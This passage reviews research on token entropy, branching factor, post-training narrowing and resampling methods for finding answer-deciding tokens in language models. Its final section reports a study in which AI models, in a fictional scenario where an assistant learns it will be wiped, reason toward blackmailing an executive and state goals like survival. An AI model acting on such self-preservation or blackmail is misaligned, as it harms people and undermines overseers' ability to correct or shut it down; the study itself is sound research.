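Wang and colleagues took every token that appeared more than 100 times in their sample and averaged the entropy over the positions where the sampler had drawn it. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "suppose" and "assume". These words connect parts of an argument or introduce an assumption. The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings and fragments of code or mathematical expressions.

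*HTPO* (2026) repeated the ranking with the same model, Qwen3-8B, at the same temperature, but on 500 questions from a different mathematics dataset. "However" and "unless" again ranked near the top, along with "hence", "therefore" and "because". The ranking therefore isn't specific to AIME, but this result doesn't show whether it holds for other models.

By contrast, in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the most common tokens among the 1% with the highest entropy were mostly functional terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting symbols such as line breaks. They found words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" instead among the 1% of tokens that had the lowest probability when the sampler drew them.

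The two groups can differ because an unlikely token can appear at a low-entropy position, like "2021" in the monarch example. Huang and colleagues conclude that entropy is a poor indicator of when a model tries a new line of reasoning.

Much of the disagreement could come from the method of counting. Suppose that "times" appears 10,000 times in a sample. At 300 of those positions the entropy is 3 nats, and at the rest it is 0.05. "Suppose" appears only 200 times, half of them at 3 nats and half at 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show how both papers could be right:

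| Token | Appearances | Average entropy | Appearances at 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| times | 10,000 | 0.14 nats | 300 |
| suppose | 200 | 1.80 nats | 100 |

Wang and colleagues measured the average entropy at the positions where a model writes a given word, and "suppose" has a much higher average than "times". Huang and colleagues looked at which words a model writes most often at its highest-entropy positions, where "times" is three times as common as "suppose".

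The threshold may matter too, since the top 1% could contain different kinds of choice from the top 20%. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* looked at the top 0.5% and judged from word clouds that these tokens typically mark meaningful turns in the reasoning.

The models also differ. Wang and colleagues used a finished reasoning model, while Huang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-14B-Base at the first step of reinforcement learning, when it was still very close to a base model. A base model may be uncertain about notation, such as whether to write a square root as a symbol or in words, and later training could remove that uncertainty. Training also changes where the connectives appear. Huang and colleagues found that after 256 steps of a standard method, "but", "wait" and "perhaps" were concentrated at positions where the model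 was already confident.

Guan and colleagues came close to a decisive test by counting individual tokens in finished reasoning models. Among the 20% of tokens that contributed most to total entropy, the most frequent were mainly transition words. But they kept only complete English words, which excluded line breaks and "sqrt". Ranking the same tokens from one model both ways, with symbols included, would show how much of the disagreement is due to how tokens are counted.

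Current evidence supports the claim that connectives in fully trained reasoning models often come from high-entropy positions. It doesn't show that most tokens at those positions are connectives, and the finding that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan a solution also counts against this.

### What an entropy histogram cannot show

A histogram of token entropy, like the one Wang and colleagues drew, doesn't include the final answers, so it can't show whether any of the uncertain tokens affected them.

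*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropy bound to rewards in reinforcement learning and stresses that entropy is an upper limit on a token's importance, not an estimate of it.

Sampling can matter even at near-certain tokens. In a 10,000-token chain of reasoning at temperature 1, the sampler could depart from the model's top choice as many as six or seven times among the half of tokens with entropy below 0.01 nats. One of those departures could be a wrong digit. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would prevent all of them.

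A text's overall entropy doesn't reveal much about its correctness, at least for code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared working and failing programs that the model OpenCoder wrote for a set of short Python exercises. The failing programs had slightly higher average entropy, but the two distributions overlapped heavily, and they also overlapped when the comparison used only the most uncertain 10% of tokens. Many of the failing programs had low entropy throughout.

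This comparison is between whole programs, so a few tokens could still have determined which programs worked. To find such tokens, researchers have to change a token and see how the rest of the text turns out.

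## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Post-training usually narrows a model's next-token distributions. At the start of a reply, the sampler can have the equivalent of a dozen equally likely tokens to choose from with a base model, but little more than one with its post-trained version. It is harder to establish how much this reduces the sampler's influence on the final answer.

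### Branching factor

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, made the most detailed comparison. Their measure is the branching factor, the effective number of next-token options averaged over a reply. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $Y$ of $N$ tokens, it is

$$B(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole reply in nats. A branching factor of 1 means that every token is forced, and 2 means as much uncertainty per token as a fair coin flip. A value of 1.2 corresponds to an average of 0.18 nats per token, and 12 to an average of 2.48.

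There are far too many possible replies to compute $H$ exactly, so Yang and Holtzman estimate it from 50 sampled replies per prompt. For short replies, they average the entropies of the next-token distributions along the way. For long ones, they use only the probabilities of the tokens that the sampler drew:

$$\hat B(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\ln P(y^{(i)} \mid x)}{|y^{(i)}|}\right)$$

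Here $M$ is the number of replies, $y^{(i)}$ is one reply and $|y^{(i)}|$ is its length. The shortcut works because, on average, a token's surprise, $-\ln P$, equals the entropy at its position. For example, an 80/20 choice has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The likelier token has a surprise of 0.22 and the other has 1.61, which average 0.50 when weighted by their probabilities. The differences between surprise and entropy mostly cancel over a long reply, and Yang and Holtzman found that about 20 tokens were enough for a usable estimate.

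The replies were sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, and the entropies were computed after truncation. A position where one token has at least 90% of the probability therefore counts as completely forced, so the branching factor reflects both the network and the sampler's truncation. It also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the ratio between a base model and its own post-trained version is more informative than a comparison between model families. The absolute values are lower bounds, because 50 replies miss some of the rarer and more uncertain paths.

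### Before and after post-training

Yang and Holtzman compared base and post-trained models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families on exam questions, news writing, stories and a task with banned words. Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. In the strongest cases, it fell from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of the reply. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The pattern also held for summarisation, for prompts in several languages and for a Qwen3 model, though the reduction was smaller in OLMo-2.

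A branching factor of 1.2 leaves little choice at each token, but over 100 tokens it compounds to $1.2^{100}$, making the reply as uncertain as a uniform choice among about 83 million texts. This is about the same uncertainty as if 26 of the tokens were fair coin flips and the other 74 were forced. With a branching factor of 12, the equivalent number of texts would have 108 digits.

The branching factor would be the same whether those 26 coin flips were all choices between "so" and "thus" or one of them decided the answer. In a pair of examples from Yang and Holtzman, it is 2 for an even choice between two near-synonyms, but only about 1.06 where a token with 1% probability leads to a very different continuation.

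### Why the range narrows as a reply grows

The branching factor also tends to fall over the course of a reply, in both base and post-trained models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters, which suggests that the drop doesn't happen only because the opening settles the topic and form of what follows.

To separate this decline from the effect of post-training, Yang and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's reply with random tokens and let the model continue. In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped after the random block, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. It stayed much lower in the post-trained models and fell faster than in the base models. The curve for one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was unclear, perhaps because its branching factor stayed between 1.1 and 1.4, where sampling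 noise can hide the trend.

Continuing from their own output therefore seems to narrow models' choice of next token, while post-training lowers the entropy at which this happens. The test rules out post-training as the sole cause of the decline in entropy, but it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the network, and a page of random tokens is an unusual text to continue from.

Yang and Holtzman also ran a test closer to what happens in an agent's run, giving models a task, a partial plan and one message from the environment. A warehouse robot, for example, learned either that its package was stable or that a cart was blocking its corridor and its grip was slipping. Messages that upset the plan led to a higher branching factor than messages that confirmed it, and so did random text. The increase was largest in the models with the least post-training and sometimes close to zero in those with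 the most. An unexpected tool result can therefore give the sampler more to choose from late in a run. However, the test used only one message at a time and didn't measure whether the agent's next action varied more.

### Steering a base model with a few words

Yang and Holtzman suspect that the base model already has the narrow distributions seen after post-training. On their account, post-training mainly teaches the model to begin with words such as "Sure", after which even a base model would have fewer plausible ways to continue.

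One experiment used a technique called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the reply. With nudging, the branching factor fell faster than when the base model wrote alone. It fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

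Part of this fall could follow from the method, since the instruct model takes over exactly where the base model is least certain. It is better evidence that the base model needed fewer interventions later on, when it was continuing a prefix the instruct model had helped write. This supports the idea that a base model can become confident once the text looks like an assistant's reply, but it doesn't show that post-training changes nothing else. For instance, a handful of words cannot explain why a reasoning model gets more problems right than its base.

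### Which stage of training narrows the model

In the checkpoints that Yang and Holtzman examined, preference training after supervised fine-tuning narrowed the models further, as measured by branching factor, but by very different amounts. In OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO made the larger cut, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

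They also tested checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open-source project for preference training. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, and only to 2.17 after the next stage. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new comparisons as the model changes, preserved more breadth. So preference training tends to narrow a model further, but it isn't always the main cause of narrowing, and its effect depends on how developers carry it out.

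In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) offer a reason for the inconsistency. They followed Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, through three training routes from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. "Think" trains the model on long written reasoning, "Instruct" trains it to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers removed any reasoning and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning, using a separate network that places similar texts close together.

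The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. This left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model, but examples from a wider range of sources restored some of the variety. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reduce or increase variety, depending on the training data and the starting point. Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the data on its own, so their comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

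RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but some of that variety reflects unreliable answers. Its variants solved 50 to 61% of problems on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

### Fewer meanings or fewer mistakes

Token entropy and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, Think used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of distinct phrases), but its stories varied much less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). A language-model judge still preferred Think's stories more than 97% of the time.

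When a task has a right answer, some of the variety a model loses in post-training comes from making fewer errors. To isolate the rest, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct replies only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 57 to 64% in mathematics and 83% in tasks with checkable formatting instructions. A model can therefore become more reliable and also produce a narrower range of correct replies.

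On the easy problems in GSM8K, post-training removed most of the sampler's effect on whether an answer was right. The base model got roughly 8.5 of its 16 attempts per problem right on average, yet it solved 94 to 97% of the problems at least once. About 44% of its attempts therefore failed on problems that it could solve. Think solved a similar share at least once but got about 15 of 16 attempts right, so fewer than 5% of its attempts failed on problems that it could solve.

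It may not do so for harder ones. Think got only about half of a set of geometry problems right, which could mean that it always fails the same half or that its success on many of them depends on chance. Consistent answers can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the models' most frequent answer out of 16 was less accurate than taking the greedy answer, because the misconception was often their most frequent answer.

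### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs so far that it stops producing new solutions, a problem known as entropy collapse. Researchers usually track it with policy entropy, which *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines as the average token entropy across a model's own replies.

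*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes one run with a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If these figures are in nats, the branching factor fell from 1.21 to 1.07. Over 100 tokens, this small drop reduces the effective number of sequences from about 146 million to 1,100.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple relationship between entropy and performance in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in the documentation for the verl training library, gives it as

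$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the training run. Since $e^H$ is the branching factor, apart from any truncation, performance rises in a straight line as the branching factor falls. Once the branching factor reaches 1, performance can't rise above $b - a$. A run that has gone from 1.2 to 1.1 has used up half of the improvement that was available to it at 1.2.

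Entropy falls because training mostly rewards tokens that were already likely. Raising a token from 90% to 95% in a two-way choice lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while raising a rare token from 10% to 20% increases it from 0.33 to 0.50. Cui and colleagues found that updates that favored likely tokens dominated throughout their runs, so entropy kept falling.

But the relationship holds only for a particular way of training. When Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduced entropy most, one version of their method kept entropy at more than ten times the level where it plateaued under the standard algorithm. The average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven mathematics benchmarks also improved, from 45.8% to 52.2%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found better test results when a stronger incentive for entropy kept it from collapsing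 early.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without losing entropy. The correlation between entropy and performance varies by task, and a more severe entropy collapse is associated with a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, a model may therefore be nearly certain of a token only because training repeatedly rewarded it.

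The training stages before reinforcement learning affect how far entropy falls. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a model had an entropy of 0.227 nats after one pass through its fine-tuning data and 0.120 after nearly six. Reinforcement learning widened the gap. On a small set of test problems, the lightly fine-tuned version had 4.3 times the entropy of the more heavily fine-tuned one at training step 10 and 12.3 times at step 400.

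### What temperature can still change

If post-training leaves fewer plausible tokens, changing the sampler's settings should matter less. Yang and Holtzman tested this on 200 questions from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models saw five worked examples and reasoned before answering. The first two columns of figures give accuracy under a common setting and under a looser one with no truncation. The last two describe the common setting, and the final column gives the standard deviation of the score between single answers, in points.

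| Model | Accuracy, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy, temperature 1, top-p 1 | Relative drop | Branching factor | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 1.31 | 31.5 |
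| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 1.35 | 36.4 |

Each post-trained model was less sensitive to the sampler's settings than the base model of its size. Yang and Holtzman report that the change for post-trained models was usually around 10% and at most 20%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the top of that range, lost a fifth of its accuracy and was slightly more sensitive than the 70-billion-parameter base model. The sampler's settings can still matter a great deal to someone using a small assistant.

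These branching factors differ only slightly between the base and post-trained models, much less than the earlier figures of 12 and 1.2. The earlier figures came from the first positions of a reply at temperature 1. The new ones are averages over whole answers at temperature 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt to show the base models what form to use.

Yet the models differ considerably in how much their scores vary between answers. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had almost the same accuracy and branching factor, but the base model's score varied much more. The DeepSeek-distilled models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the smaller one's variation was 27.1 points and the larger one's 14.3. Yang and Holtzman call the branching factor a good predictor of this variation, which is reasonable for models of the same size but not across sizes.

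Temperature had an even weaker effect after fine-tuning in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Sha and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play variants of noughts and crosses, then fine-tuned it on examples that showed one best move for each position. Before this training, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of play by 0.727, and raising it further to 1.3 added another 0.481. Afterwards, the same changes added only 0.088 and 0.059, and the second increase was barely distinguishable from zero. The paper calls the starting model "base", but Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so this result shows the effect of further supervised fine-tuning.

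Temperature has little effect on a choice that post-training has made nearly certain. If a base model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, the less likely one has a probability of about 6% at temperature 0.3 and 34% at 1.3. If post-training changes the split to 99.9% and 0.1%, the less likely token has practically no chance at temperature 0.3 and still only 0.5% at 1.3.

Nor did good play require so much narrowing. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are optimal, and a player chooses an optimal move with probability $p$. The highest possible entropy, in bits, is

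$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice between playing well and playing badly. With two optimal moves, a perfect player can still have a full bit of entropy by choosing evenly between them. The fine-tuned models were often far below this limit, and their entropy fell early in training, before their accuracy had caught up. Training on every optimal move preserved more of it.

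Users sometimes want an unpredictable result. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for random numbers and had them play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. Post-trained models favoured the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions, while base models did better. The sampler still draws at random, but it can produce an even spread of numbers only if the network assigns them similar probabilities.

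### A puzzling result from resampling

Yang and Holtzman also tried to test whether models commit to a course as they write. They cut off answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases. They concluded that post-trained models do commit to a course, and that changing it late leads to more errors.

But resampling the rest of an answer under the same settings cannot change mean accuracy, except through sampling error, because the original ending was sampled the same way. Something else must have differed, and the paper's description of its methods includes neither the baseline nor the rule for selecting prefixes.

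The model may not have redrawn freely. The preprint's introduction describes forcing the model to choose an alternative to its top-ranked token, whereas a later passage describes only a newly sampled continuation. Forcing an alternative can easily lower accuracy. In the monarch example, forbidding "2024" would leave only "2021" and reduce accuracy from 95% to zero.

The score may also have been a majority vote. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study, reports a related experiment in which majority votes did better after early branching than after late branching. In the earlier example, half of the prefixes lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Answers sampled from scratch are therefore right 60% of the time, and if there is only one possible wrong answer, a large enough vote among them will almost always be right. If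 all the votes continue from one prefix, the majority is right only when that prefix is a good one, which is half the time. Mean accuracy is 60% in both cases. A later cut would make the problem worse, because the votes would share more of their text.

Keeping only prefixes whose original answers were correct would also produce a drop. In this example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75% on resampling because of the selection alone.

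Any of these could explain the result, so it isn't good evidence that a late redraw harms an answer. A drop in the mean also wouldn't show that a model had committed to an answer. If it had committed by token 200, nearly all new continuations from that point should reach the same answer as the original, whether right or wrong.

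## Resampling experiments that ask whether one token changes the answer

To find out whether a token changes the answer, researchers can replace it with another, let the model finish the text many times and count the answers. Bigelow and colleagues did this throughout whole replies in 2024, using a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. They found single tokens after which a model's likely answer changed completely. Later work with more rollouts suggests that such tokens exist but are rare, and that much of the smaller variation in this kind of data is noise.

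### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, prompting it to reason step by step on most tasks. The model is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

The analysis starts from a single reply written by greedy decoding, called the base path. At every position, the researchers list up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. For each token, they keep the base path up to that position, add the token and let the model finish the reply 30 times. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracts the final answer from each completed reply.

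This gives an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each token $w$ at position $t$. Averaging these by the tokens' probabilities gives the outcome distribution for the position as a whole:

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

In the monarch example, the outcome distribution at the position of the year is 95% King Charles and 5% Queen Elizabeth. After the greedy token, "2024", it is 100% Charles.

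### An actress and a parenthesis

One question in the study depends on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was also the most common one when GPT-3.5 wrote 300 replies from scratch. In the base path, however, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967.

Robin Tunney remained the leading answer until token 34, where the base path has "Mia" but "Robin" was also probable. Once "Mia" was in the text, nearly all the rollouts ended with Mia Sara. The base path then includes a false claim that she appeared in a particular film. The wrong name's probability was almost 100% by the end of the reply, although no answer had more than about 40% at the start. Greedy decoding always gets this question wrong, while random sampling has a fair chance of getting it right.

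The decisive token can also look trivial. In a word problem about energy use, GPT-3.5 had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening parenthesis or with "by". The most common answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by". Both are wrong, and the right answer, 21, was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through. Since the two wrong amounts differ by a factor of seven, the continuations may have differed in whether they multiplied by the days in a week.

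In a physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the reply stated an acceleration. The network gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. The base path contained 9.8, although the equation in its previous sentence works out to 8.9, the right answer.

### Change points

To find these jumps automatically, the researchers reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the reply:

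$$y_t = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(o_t(k) - o_0(k)\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $k$. A statistical program called BEAST then fits straight lines to the series and estimates where one line ends and the next begins. The researchers count a reply as having a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as no break.

The distance alone doesn't show which answer gained. If three answers start with equal shares, certainty in any one of them gives the same distance from the start, 0.82, so the program could miss a switch from one to another. BEAST also tends to find false breaks in nearly flat series because it rescales them, which magnifies tiny movements. To reduce these, the researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to each series.

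### Survival

Change points show only how the outcome shifts along the base path. To study the tokens that greedy decoding did not choose, Bigelow and colleagues used survival analysis, a technique common in medical statistics. They define the hazard $h(t)$ as the total probability of the alternative tokens at position $t$ whose outcome distributions differ from the greedy token's by more than a set distance. The main results use a distance of 0.6. For a question with two possible answers, an alternative must change each answer's probability by at least 42 percentage points to count toward the hazard.

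Survival, $S(t)$, is meant to be the chance of getting through the first $t$ positions without drawing such a token. The paper prints it as

$$S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'=1}^{t} h(t')$$

but the standard formula is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

If the hazard is 0.1 at each of ten positions, the standard formula gives a survival of 35%. The formula printed in the paper gives almost exactly 100%, and survival would rise with each added position. The paper describes survival as falling over the reply, so its calculations probably used the standard formula.

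The table shows the results for seven tasks, with about 30 items each.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean final survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | .20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | .30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | .33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems | 27% | .18 |
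| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | .13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that link several facts | 32% | .26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | .27 |

With so few items, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 27% to 61% for MMLU and 14% to 44% for GSM8K, so the difference between the two benchmarks could be due to chance.

Many change points in LastLetter occur where the model begins to write the answer. The token sampled there determines the answer, but it isn't a turning point in the reasoning.

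### Problems with the survival figures

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a reply is unlikely to get through decoding without a major shift in its likely outcome. The CoinFlip result casts doubt on this, because mean survival was only .20 even though the outcome distribution hardly moved from start to finish in most items. If tokens that changed the answer were that common, many rollouts from the start would have drawn one and ended in the other answer. A survival of .20 would require that at most about two-thirds of rollouts from the start ended in the base path's answer.

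The weighting of the rollouts might explain the conflict. According to the paper, each rollout's weight is proportional to the probability of its whole text. The sampler already draws probable texts more often, so this counts their probability twice. It can also let one rollout outweigh all the others, because a rollout with 5 nats less total surprise than another gets 148 times the weight. Short texts usually have the least total surprise, so one short, unusual reply could outweigh 29 longer ones.

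The weighting also makes noise more likely to push the distance past the threshold. Suppose two tokens both lead to a 50/50 outcome. With 30 equally weighted rollouts for each token, the estimated distributions would be more than 0.6 apart in only about 0.1% of comparisons. If the weighting left only three rollouts on each side with real influence, the distributions would be that far apart in 22% of comparisons.

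The survival calculation treats each position on the base path as a separate test, as if the model returned to the path after every harmless alternative. A real run continues from the token it drew and may never reach the later positions. Even with perfect estimates, low survival therefore overstates the chance that a run will leave the base path at a token that changes the outcome.

The researchers found almost no correlation between a reply's survival and its number of change points. They suggest that the two methods detect different tokens, but noise in either measure would also weaken the correlation.

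### What a greedy path leaves out

The base path always takes the most probable token, so it can't show the damage done by an unlucky draw. In the monarch example, it takes "2024" and so doesn't show the large loss after "2021". The more probable a token is, the less drawing it can change the outcome, so drawing "9" in the physics question could raise the share of 9.8 by at most 46 points.

Survival analysis does include such alternatives, but only those with a probability of at least 5%, so it would miss the rare slips that can add up over a long solution.

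Bigelow and colleagues report that many of the strongest change points fall on high-probability tokens. Since nearly certain tokens can't move the outcome much, some of these change points may be noise. The program may also place a change one token late, for example on "Sara" instead of "Mia".

The method is expensive too. Each base path took about a million tokens, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, and the whole study cost about $500. The researchers found similar numbers of change points with only 10 to 20 rollouts per token, which suggests they could have halved the cost, though the similar counts don't show that the change points were real.

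### More rollouts and less noise

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement comes from using too few rollouts. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two open 8-billion-parameter models, resampling Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at greater length, at every sentence. They ran 200 rollouts for each plausible token, which took 1.77 billion tokens in total. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction.

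With more rollouts, the outcome distributions became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at only a few points. The remaining jitter shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of rollouts, as expected for sampling noise. If an answer's true share is 50% and only one next token is plausible, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 rollouts, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. So with 30 rollouts, neighbouring positions can easily appear to differ by 10 points even when the answer's true share is the same at both.

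Most of the 100 questions seem to have had no single step that moved the outcome by more than 15 points. The tests of accuracy near forks included 35 questions when a fork meant a shift of more than 15 points, and 21 when it meant more than 20.

Individual tokens also tend to have modest effects on success. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 128 rollouts for each plausible token at 500 uncertain positions in mathematical reasoning. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The true average is probably smaller, because five tokens that all had a 50% success rate would show a gap of about 10 points by chance.

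*Forking Fast* also introduces an analysis that takes less compute. It uses the counts of each answer instead of how much they differ from the counts at the start, so it can detect a switch from one answer to another. An algorithm called PELT divides the reply into segments at sharp changes. Within each segment, the method combines the counts from nearby positions, with more weight on the closest ones.

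With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this smoothing improves accuracy as much as running 3.3 times as many rollouts. With 100 rollouts, it makes no difference. At the largest forks, the unsmoothed counts are slightly more accurate. Sampling every 16 tokens misses most forks.

The new study keeps the greedy base path and the 5% cutoff, and covers only small models and multiple-choice questions. It limits each rollout to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. In one DeepSeek example, the fork is simply the point where the rollouts stop reaching an answer.

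A length limit can also create the opposite illusion. As a solution grows, the remaining work may start to fit within the limit, so success rises sharply even though no important choice occurred. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found such apparent breakthroughs in Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model. When Bulut raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 reasoning tokens, the model could solve the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of its original attempt.

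Bulut therefore compared partial solutions with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 problems and two models, only 1 of the 178 problem-model pairs had a partial solution with a large advantage that longer fresh attempts couldn't match. Partial solutions were still useful, mostly because they saved tokens. Researchers who find a sudden improvement should check whether starting again with more tokens would do just as well.

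### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at each sentence instead. They chose ten maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it, at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

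A rollout that starts before a sentence may simply write it again in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used a separate network to compare meanings, and kept only the rollouts whose replacement sentence differed enough from the original. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{different sentence}) \,\|\, p(A \mid \text{original sentence})\,\big]$$

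Here $A$ is the final answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If there is only one wrong answer, and the model is right 80% of the time after the original sentence and 50% after a different one, the importance is 0.22 nats.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that revisited earlier work, had more influence than those that carried out calculations. The researchers found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

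Interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once produced a different ranking. Calculations then had the largest effect, because they supply the numbers needed for an immediate answer. But if the model was going to do the calculation anyway, the important choice came earlier.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s needs four. Counting four for every 6 gives 20. In one solution, the model started towards 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It jumped at sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. The calculations that produced 19 came later, and forcing the model to answer immediately at sentence 13 did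 not reveal that sentence's importance.

But counterfactual importance doesn't measure how much the sampler decides. Suppose 95 of 100 rollouts repeat a calculation correctly and five make an error. The measure compares the original with those five, so the sentence can score highly even though the sampler rarely draws an alternative. The score is also unreliable when it is based on so few rollouts. Resampling more often replaced planning and uncertainty sentences with something different in meaning, so the sampler probably has more influence over those sentences than over calculations.

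### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can express it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they took 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

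The researchers measured a sentence's resilience by resampling repeatedly until its idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared most easily, usually after one to four rounds. They then compared the original outcomes with those of rollouts in which the idea never returned.

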